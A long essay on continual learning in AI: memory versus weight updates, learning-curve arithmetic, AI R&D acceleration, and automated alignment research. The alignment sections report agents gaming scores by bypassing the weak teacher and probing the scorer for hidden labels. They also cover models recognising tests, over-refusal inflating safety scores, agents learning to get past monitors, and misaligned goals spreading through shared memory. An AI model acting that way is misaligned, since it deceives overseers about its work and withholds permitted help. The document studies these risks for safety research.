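The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that there may be an overhang, meaning a stock of methods that developers have not yet used but that could soon add a major ability, continual learning, to leading models. It points out that models already store a huge amount of knowledge in their weights and learn quickly in context, and that they lack only a connection between the two.

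Two designs from Google researchers, Titans and Hope, change some of their weights as they process new material. Titans contains a small memory network that changes its weights when the input is surprising. Hope goes further by giving different parts of the model different speeds of change, so that some hold recent material and others keep older material. In one experiment, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of the first language when it learned the second. With three speeds of change, it did almost as well as a model that had learned only one language.

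The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, although the researchers also added part of Hope to an existing model with 8 billion. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the results hold in much larger models. A reader of the essay also objected that the books and documents used for long-context training contain few examples of someone failing, getting feedback and improving. A model with the right design might still not learn from experience until developers collect such examples.

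*Prosaic Continual Learning*, by contrast, says that updating weights during use generally leads to catastrophic forgetting, or to very small changes because useful data is so scarce. It says context and memory could then substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes. Transformer reports, however, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck that would take more than a few years to remove, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed.

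The overhang argument is strongest for updates that a developer shares among all its users, since Cursor already makes them several times a day. It is much weaker for an instance that keeps its own weights and learns a job over time, as an employee does. The small experiments make such an instance plausible, but a company would have to solve several practical problems to offer one.

### Cost, privacy, testing and merging

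AI instances are cheap because they share one set of weights. A server loads the weights once and uses them to answer many customers' requests together. Giving each customer different weights loses much of that saving and takes more storage. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so separate copies for 1,000 customers would take up 200,000 gigabytes. In one of Tandon and colleagues' models, about 12% of the weights change during use. If the same share changed here, storing only the changed weights for each customer would take 24,000 gigabytes, plus one shared set. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that the first uses of continual learning will be updates that a developer computes once and shares among many users. It also says custom weights could pay off for a large company, because they might cost less than a senior engineer.

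Such a company would want to train the weights on its code, documents and internal messages. A model trained on those records might repeat parts of them, so the company could not safely share the weights with a competitor. Privacy therefore limits how far one customer's lessons can spread. Mistakes are also harder to undo in weights than in a written file, where anyone can delete a line, because reliably removing one record's influence may require retraining without it.

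Testing one model is manageable, but testing thousands is much harder. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many existing evaluation methods assume a single model that does not change. One answer is to check every update automatically. *STABLE* (2025) adds a program to SEAL that measures how much forgetting each proposed edit would cause, then accepts, weakens or rejects the edit.

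Even careful checks can miss a slow decline. A model that changes every five hours is updated 1,752 times a year. If each update removed 0.05% of some old ability, a single test would probably not detect the loss, but after a year only 42% of the ability would remain (0.9995^1752 ≈ 0.42). A developer can guard against this by comparing each new version with a much older one as well as with the one before it.

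Combining what many instances have learned is harder in weights than in files, where a program can list everyone's notes. Suppose two copies of the delivery network each learn from overseas parcels, and each raises its handling and overseas weights by 1. Adding both changes to the original would make the overseas prediction five days instead of the correct three, while averaging them would give three. But if only one copy had trained on overseas parcels and the other had learned nothing new, averaging would halve the correction and leave the prediction at two days. The right rule depends on whether the instances learned the same thing, which is hard to tell from millions of changed weights.

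Cursor avoids the problem by pooling the records and training one model on all of them. This requires customers to let their records leave their own systems. Lessons can also still interfere with one another during training. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on 200 passages at once instead of one, its accuracy fell from 47.0% to 43.8%.

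## When would AI instances improve faster than a human workforce?

AI instances can complete far more work than a human team, but the rest of the workforce may learn much less from each piece of work. A simple calculation helps compare these two differences. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe any real laboratory.

### One curve for both workforces

Suppose a human team completes 100 similar research projects a month, follows an 80% curve and forgets nothing. An AI workforce completes 10,000 a month. At the end of month 1, both have an experience stock of 100 projects, which the AI instances owe to their training, and both need the same labour per project. Call that amount 100%. From then on, each workforce adds n × k to its stock every month, where n is the number of projects it completes and k is the share of their experience that later projects benefit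 from:

E(t) = 100 + (t − 1) × n × k

labour per project = (E(t) / 100)^(−0.322)

For the human team, k is 1. Its stock reaches 1,200 projects after 12 months. A project then takes about 45% of the labour it took after month 1, since 12^(−0.322) ≈ 0.45.

If the AI instances keep nothing, they still need 100% after 120,000 projects. If they keep 1%, they also add 100 projects a month and match the humans, and above 1% they improve faster. The break-even share is the human team's output divided by the AI workforce's, so instances that did a thousand times as much work as the team would need to keep only 0.1% to match it.

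An archive that no instance reads has a k, the share of experience that instances retain, of zero, even if the archive is complete. One good rule drawn from a hundred failures may preserve most of their lessons. Nobody has measured k for a working AI system. Benchmark gains from written memory are differences between scores, with no obvious way to convert them into a share of experience.

Now suppose that the 1% reaches the instances only through retraining, with a new model at month 6. They stay at 100% until then, when 600 projects' worth of experience arrives at once and they drop to 56%, level with the human team. They stay at 56% until the next model, while the team continues down to 45%. If training and testing take three months, the model released at month 6 includes only the first three months' experience, and the instances drop only to 70%.

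A modest increase in k makes up for the wait. With the month-6 model, instances that keep 2.2% reach 45% immediately, half a year before the humans do. Instances that keep 10% reach 28%.

### When copies repeat each other's experience

Ten thousand projects may contain far fewer than ten thousand lessons. Instances with the same weights tend to try the same approach, make the same mistake and find the same remedy. Statisticians face a similar problem in surveys, where people from one household give similar answers, and they correct for it with a standard formula:

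independent projects = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of projects, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. In statistics, the formula gives how many independent measurements would give an average as precise as that of N correlated ones. Applying it to lessons rather than measurements is an analogy.

With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the formula gives 10,000 / 100.99, or about 99 independent projects. Even if the AI workforce kept everything it learned, it would barely match the human team. Adding instances would hardly help. Even a million projects a month would be equivalent to about 100 independent ones, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100.

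Keeping more of the experience helps only modestly when the copies overlap this much. Under the formula, a random 1% of the 10,000 projects, or 100 projects, is equivalent to 50 independent ones. Keeping all 10,000 raises that only to 99. The developer would do better to reduce ρ, for example by giving instances different problems or methods, or by using several different models. At a ρ of 0.001, the 10,000 projects are equivalent to 909 independent ones.

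The formula is somewhat biased against the AI instances, because human projects overlap too. It would also reduce the team's 100 projects to 50. But the wartime learning curves already include the effect of repetition, since each B-17 was much like the last, so ρ should cover only the extra overlap from copies working at the same time. On the other hand, the calculation favors the AI instances by assuming that each month brings new lessons. If projects overlap as much across months as within a month, the total never passes 100 and the AI workforce stops improving after month 1.

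In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expects returns to diminish more gently. He writes that the first thousand AI consultants a company deploys would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and suggests that the result might be a power law in the number of instances. The two assumptions give very different results for large workforces. On an 80% curve, going from a thousand instances to a million would cut labour by about 89%. Under the correlation formula with ρ = 0.01, the same increase would raise the number of independent projects from 91 to 100 and cut labour by about 3%. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how often the work turns up something rare and important. Patel doubts that the millionth consultant would see much that the others had missed.

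### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The AI workforce completes 10,000 projects a month throughout.

| Workforce | Experience stock at month 12 | Labour per project |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, forgetting nothing | 1,200 | 45% |
| Humans, keeping 96% of their stock each month | 968 | 48% |
| Humans, keeping 75% of their stock each month | 387 | 65% |
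| AI, keeping nothing | 100 | 100% |
| AI, keeping 0.1% | 210 | 79% |
| AI, keeping 1% | 1,200 | 45% |
| AI, keeping 1%, with one retraining at month 6 | 600 | 56% |
| AI, keeping 1%, on a 90% curve | 1,200 | 69% |
| AI, keeping 10% | 11,100 | 22% |
| AI, keeping everything, with ρ = 0.01 | 1,189 | 45% |
| AI, keeping everything, with ρ = 0.001 | 10,101 | 23% |
| AI, keeping everything, with no duplication | 110,100 | 10% |

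Human forgetting makes little difference over a year at the rate Benkard estimated for Lockheed. It matters a lot only at the 25% monthly loss from the disputed shipyard estimate. The share of experience that AI instances keep matters more, mainly because its plausible range is so wide. Each tenfold increase in the experience they add eventually cuts labour by about half.

The slope of the learning curve matters at least as much. The calculation assumes an 80% curve for both workforces, but nobody has shown that AI instances learn as much as people do from the same amount of experience. If AI instances were on a 90% curve, they would have to keep about 17% of their experience, instead of 1%, to match the human team after a year. The research agents that Qin and colleagues tested seemed to stop improving after about four related problems, which hints at a flatter curve, though there were very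 few runs.

The assumption that both workforces start equal may be the least realistic. If AI instances begin at half the human labour per project and never improve, the human team overtakes them in month 9. If they begin at a quarter, the team needs 74 months, and at a tenth, more than a century. With a large enough head start, the AI workforce can therefore stay ahead over any period that a research manager cares about, even if it improves more slowly or not at all.

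This applies only while the work stays similar. A head start on familiar problems may disappear when the problems are new, and then the speed of learning matters again.

### Is on-the-job learning the missing piece?

Patel regards the lack of such learning as a main reason why AI labour is worth so much less than human labour. The essay describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because a job involves a hundred such small tasks a day, and it is not worth building a separate training pipeline for each one, down to the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides. A human picks these tasks up from a few remarks and some practice.

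Patel also points to AI companies' spending on elaborate practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel. Patel argues that much of this effort would be wasted if models could soon learn on the job. Teaching a common skill once in training could still be more efficient than teaching it repeatedly in use, and Patel accepts this for browsers but not for the knowledge specific to one company. In December 2025, Patel predicted that a company would release something it called continual learning within a year, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

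Supporters of prosaic continual learning disagree because they expect better notes and longer context windows to be enough. In this approach, an instance writes a few short memories after each task, which every later instance loads, and detailed documentation that later instances can look up as needed. A new model receives both and condenses them. Supporters think results have been weak so far because models were not yet good at judging what a fresh instance would need to know, and they expect training to improve this.

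One instance doing one job seems to have enough room for its memories in its context window. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of them, and each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories. At ten tasks a day, the memories fill the other half in 50 days, and by then a new model with a larger window may be close.

The same space holds 500 notes, so a workforce that completes 10,000 projects a month fills it within two days, after 5% of the first month's projects. If each note preserved everything a project had taught, the stock would stop at 600 projects and labour at 56%, which the human team reaches in month 6. To get further, instances must merge many lessons into one or find the right page of the documentation when they need it. The prosaic view therefore depends more on how well models summarize and search than on the length of the window.

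The aircraft factories count against a strong version of Patel's argument. Boeing improved greatly while losing most of its craftsmen, because its production system retained much of the plant's knowledge. A laboratory could preserve knowledge about its slides in the same way, by keeping a set of labelled examples for every new instance to consult.

Preparing the examples saves time overall only if the laboratory has enough slides. If the preparation takes 40 hours and saves 5 minutes a slide, the laboratory recovers that time after 480 slides. Boeing could justify its jigs because it was building thousands of nearly identical bombers. Patel's argument is much stronger for small, changing tasks that nobody repeats often enough to justify such preparation.

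The factory evidence does not fully support the prosaic view either, because Boeing sent its new plants experienced staff as well as documents. A note is also a weaker aid than a jig, because an instance has to find it, treat it as true and apply it correctly. A program or a change to the harness is closer to a jig.

Google has already made gains of this kind with AlphaEvolve, a system described in Sina Tech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese account of recent interviews with the head of Google DeepMind. Gemini models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the system builds on the best. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling method that frees an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by about 1%.

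Organizing work differently can also help. In Google's coding product, a model called Carbon plans and reviews the code, and another called Hydrogen writes and tests it. Google reports that this uses 24% less of a customer's allowance and finishes tasks 19% faster. As in Adam Smith's pin factory, though, these savings need not come from experience.

A reader who replied to Patel's essay suggested that many instances together could make up for the slow learning of each one. Tens of thousands of copies could do a job, identify the skills they lacked, build practice environments and train the next model on them. Such a collective might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn faster, because it would collect data in so many places at once. In the calculation above, a thousandfold disadvantage means a k of 0.1%, so the collective would learn as much from 10,000 projects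 as people learn from ten. That is more than one researcher learns by completing a project a month, but less than a team learns by completing 100.

The reader also pointed out that a company cannot learn to win wars by sending a thousand copies to a thousand different wars. Where experience is scarce, how much an instance learns from each case matters more than the number of instances, and Patel's concern fully applies.

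### What AI companies' own progress reveals

An AI company is the closest real counterpart to the two workforces in the calculation, since people and instances there work on similar problems for months. Evidence that such companies are speeding up is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

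Those findings are compatible. If coding had taken 30% of the lab's hours and AI cut that by 90%, the work would still need 73% of the original hours. Time spent guiding the AI would add to that.

A steady pace also doesn't rule out learning, because harder problems can hide the gain. The lab's finding combines the effects of problem difficulty, computing power, human skill and AI skill, so no one can tell from it how much learning contributed.

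Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, sounded more positive in an interview on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

Kavukcuoglu's other remarks make it hard to credit those releases to anything instances had recently learned. Sina Tech reports that the lab had chosen its successful research directions six or seven months earlier, and that each generation of Gemini rests on at least a year of research. AI agents control part of the computing power for Gemini research and run some experiments on their own, but they do not yet complete the full cycle from a new idea to a new model. Google's parent company also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure during the year. Agents that run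 more experiments add labour, and a better model raises the starting level, but neither requires instances to improve with practice.

A larger speed-up at Anthropic raises the same difficulty. After eleven weeks there, the evaluation group METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders cannot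 check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than double the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the product of training compute and better methods. If each had contributed half of past growth and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold increase needs nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a labour multiplier of 4 to 9, and raises it to perhaps 10 because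 the easier ideas are running out. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

Experience alone is unlikely to have produced a gain that large. On an 80% learning curve, the stock of experience would have to grow almost 1,300-fold to produce a tenfold saving. Newer models and more instances are more plausible explanations, and Anthropic released several models during the period. To isolate the effect of learning, a company would have to keep one model's weights fixed for some months, then time the same kinds of task with and without the notes, tools and harness changes that had built up.

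Public competitions come a little closer to such a test, because the goal stays the same from year to year. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examines speed records for training a small language model (nanoGPT) and an image classifier (CIFAR-10). AI had contributed to both series of records, but neither showed a clear acceleration. The note calls this somewhat puzzling, because in January Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used a simple model to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried.

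Progress in these contests did not accelerate, probably because the remaining improvements had become harder to find. Forgetting is a poor explanation, because the record-setting programs are public and a new instance can start from the best one.

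## What changes when the work is alignment research?

Alignment researchers often have no clear test of whether their work has succeeded. Boeing's managers knew when an airplane was finished, and an Army inspector soon told them if it was faulty. Hut 6 knew it had the right settings when a message came out as German. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely test this by giving it one.

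Alignment researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on weaker models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding what a test result implies about a future model may well be one of them.

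This matters for learning because a memory system or a training run stores whatever seemed to work. Suppose an instance trains a model to be more honest, the model's score on a deception test improves, and the instance saves a note that the method works. If the model has only learned to recognize the test, every later instance inherits a false note. Ordinary alignment research may never contradict it.

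Training on reviewers' approval has a related problem. Suppose 20 of every 100 research reports contain a serious error and reviewers catch 16. If training removes the kinds of error that reviewers catch, only 4 reports are still wrong, but reviewers find no errors and the research record looks perfect. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In their example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

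### A problem with a clear score

Some alignment problems do have a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chat replies. The task is to train a stronger model with only those imperfect labels and get as close as possible to what it could do with correct ones. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

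PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6% and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Each instance worked in its own isolated environment, posted findings to a shared forum, uploaded code to a common store, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction but no set procedure. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat data. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

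The comparison somewhat favours the agents. Two people working eight-hour days would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and the people were adapting existing methods rather than looking for new ones. Cost probably does not explain the difference, though, since 112 hours at an assumed $150 an hour comes to $16,800.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective score. Even so, the agents found ways to cheat that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Agents also recovered hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

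### More experience, or more attempts?

The best score so far rose during the run, but it can never fall, and it can rise through luck alone. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores differ only through random noise, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is about 5 points of apparent progress. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.

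Variety among the attempts probably matters as well as their number, as the calculation about duplicated experience would predict. When Wen and colleagues started nine agents without separate directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached almost three times the human PGR, compared with four times when nine agents had separate directions.

Trial versions of the system give better hints of learning. The agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large list of specific ideas in advance than when they devised ideas as they went, partly because the list made it harder to change direction after early failures. They did best when the harness copied all findings into each agent's workspace for them to browse, instead of making them search a database. Experience within a run therefore probably helped, although Wen and colleagues did not test either result at full scale.

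A follow-up study tested what happens when agents lose parts of their shared memory. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures, one at a time. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and started again in a fresh session. Only written records carried over: a file of the agent's own attempts, the team's shared forum and leaderboard, and a survey of published research.

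A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The table gives the best score on sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) after 150 methods.

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet and no survey | 20.7% |
| No internet, but a survey prepared in advance | 29.4% |

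We cannot tell from the table how much shared experience contributed. Sharing results appeared to add about six points, but agents without internet access, working from a ready-made survey, beat the full setup by about as much, and it is hard to see why losing the internet would help. Each result comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same setup differ by more than these gaps.

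The human comparison in this study mostly shows the value of feedback. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods, and the agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no clear difference to their results.

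Longer runs eventually stopped improving. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 72 billion weights. They found their best solution by the third day, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. The experiment did not test whether the same agents would have started a new alignment problem from a better position, as a learning curve would require.

### Did the findings work elsewhere?

The best method from the weak-to-strong project reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their setup was partly responsible, but they also found that the agents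 tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they use.

Chen and colleagues show how a narrow score can produce a false lesson. One team worked on prompt injection, in which text that a model is processing contains hidden instructions, and saw scores from only one test. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two related tests the team had never seen, it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model became worse. An instance could have taken the 71% as excellent evidence and wrongly recorded that the method prevents prompt injection.

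Scoring several tests together worked much better. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a hidden test, and the benefits held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version.

Even a broad score can reward the wrong behaviour. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring version reached 48 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version reached only 22. Chen and colleagues had added a check for excessive refusals in advance because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer. Without the check, the agents' records would have listed the methods that caused the most refusals as the best ones.

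### Judging what is worth testing

Before any of this, someone has to decide which threats are worth testing. A laboratory might have to choose between studying models that deceive their developers and studying failures that appear only when many agents work together, with no server to score the choice.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals that Claude had written. Their estimated agreement was 53% at first, barely above chance. It rose to 68% for opinions they held strongly after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A memory system that stored one reviewer's first opinion as a lesson would therefore store mostly noise.

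Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals with clear differences in their ratings, and estimated human agreement on them at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points, and agreeing with researchers is not the same as being right. Even so, the models probably have weaker judgement here than on problems with a score.

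That is compatible with the rapid progress that Jaffe and Sherburn measured in choosing experiments. Their test supplied the research problem, so it did not measure the ability to pick one, which is also part of research judgement.

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of judgement. This is plausible when a score can sort the ideas, but without one, more ideas mean more judging. Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If 25 independent judges were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 85% of the time. Twenty-five instances with the same weights would gain much less because they share many blind spots.

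Human researchers develop this judgement over years, largely by learning more from each project than whether it succeeded. A researcher can predict an experiment's outcome and, if the prediction is wrong, work out whether the cause was the idea, the execution or bad luck. They can also guess what a mentor will say about a plan and, if they guess wrong, work out why. If a project takes a year, someone who learns only whether each one succeeded gets at most ten bits of information in a decade. Making twenty yes-or-no predictions per project could provide up to twenty times as much.

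An instance could follow the same routine and save its predictions in a memory file. Agents have an advantage in raw material because their logs record the failed ideas that published papers usually omit, as Wen and colleagues point out. Using those logs to judge a new case is difficult. Even on much simpler tasks, where someone can check the answer, models are poor at choosing which lessons to record.

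### Why more evidence may not correct a mistake

Combining results also requires judgement. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Suppose scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and each result is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

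Suppose all ten papers rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. Then the odds that the model is safe can't exceed 10 to 1, however many papers the agents write, and the chance of scheming is about 9% rather than 1 in 59,000. Instances with the same weights are especially likely to share such an assumption, and a shared memory could spread it further.

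Most sciences recover from errors of this kind. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on later correction, because a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. The argument is strongest for the final decision to deploy a dangerous system. Researchers can still learn from failures in weaker models, where mistakes do less harm, although those lessons may not apply to stronger ones.

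### The price of learning on the job

A model with fixed weights remains the one its developer tested, but a growing memory changes the conditions under which it works, which may affect its behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers may struggle to imitate months of real memories, because each entry depends on what happened earlier. They could test the agent again during use, but this would take considerable resources.

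Continual weight updates can also outpace safety testing. If a full safety test takes a week and the weights change every five hours, as they can at Cursor, the model will have changed 33 times before the results arrive.

New training can also erase safe behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that no barrier separates the weights that make a model safe from those that make it capable. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), further training can weaken safe behaviour, a form of catastrophic forgetting, even when the new data is entirely harmless.

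Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that the training examples that change the weights most also damage safety most. Examples with a moderate effect on the weights taught the new task with little loss of safety. A developer could leave out the damaging examples, but for a research agent these may include the surprising results it would learn the most from.

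The danger that an agent's goals will change is more speculative. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares it to how work changes people. For example, someone whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about time. An agent might also notice that two of its goals conflict, decide that one always comes first, and save that conclusion. Without memory, the conclusion would disappear when the session ended, but a shared memory could pass it to every other instance. Goals that involve influencing future instances might spread most readily, because an instance with such a goal has a reason to write it down.

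The post's closest real case is chatbot personas that persuaded users to post text that recreated the personas in other chats. This shows that a persona can spread, but not that research agents would acquire dangerous goals through their work. Alignment research carries an extra risk because the agents may read about the tests and monitors that developers use on them. If an agent also learns from a monitor's verdicts on its output, it is in effect training to get past the monitor.

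Persistent learning could also make agents safer. If an agent keeps its memories in ordinary language, a person or another model can inspect what it has retained as well as what it is doing now. Developers could correct a newly discovered fault without waiting for the next major release. An honest agent with a record of its past actions could explain them better. According to the post, though, a method that works well for teaching skills may not work as well for correcting values.

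### Three ways to let research agents learn

The main options differ in what testers can examine and how easily developers can reverse a mistake.

| Option | What testers can examine | How to remove a bad lesson | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only memory, fixed weights | The tested model and a readable file | Delete the entry and check work that relied on it | The instance must find the lesson and apply it correctly |
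| Scheduled retraining with fresh tests | Each new version before use | Return to the old version or retrain without the bad records | Lessons may wait months to reach the weights |
| Continual weight updates | Snapshots, which soon go out of date | Return to an earlier snapshot, losing later lessons too | Behaviour may change between tests |

Text-only memory is the easiest to supervise, but it can still do harm. Agents can copy a file more easily than a set of weights, and a thousand instances may act on a bad entry before anyone deletes it. For alignment work, an entry should record which tests supported a method, which models it worked on and whether anyone has tried it elsewhere. The entry for the prompt injection method would then list a success on one test and two failures.

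Scheduled retraining can turn the better-supported lessons into skills, and it gives developers a set time to repeat their safety tests. At present, it seems most sensible to keep recent findings in text and retrain on those that have held up in new settings. This slows learning, which matters if safety research has to keep pace with rapid progress in AI capabilities.

Continual weight updates would be easier to justify if developers could limit how far the model drifts from its tested version and withhold any update that a monitor rejects. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that some of the hardest research problems could still require updates with no limit on drift. In one scenario, which the post calls plausible but of uncertain likelihood, companies keep agents that learn this way mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots to everyone else.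 The scenario assumes that neither open-source competitors nor regulators push companies to do otherwise. If alignment research needs such agents, the agents whose behaviour is hardest to test would help decide whether the next model is safe.
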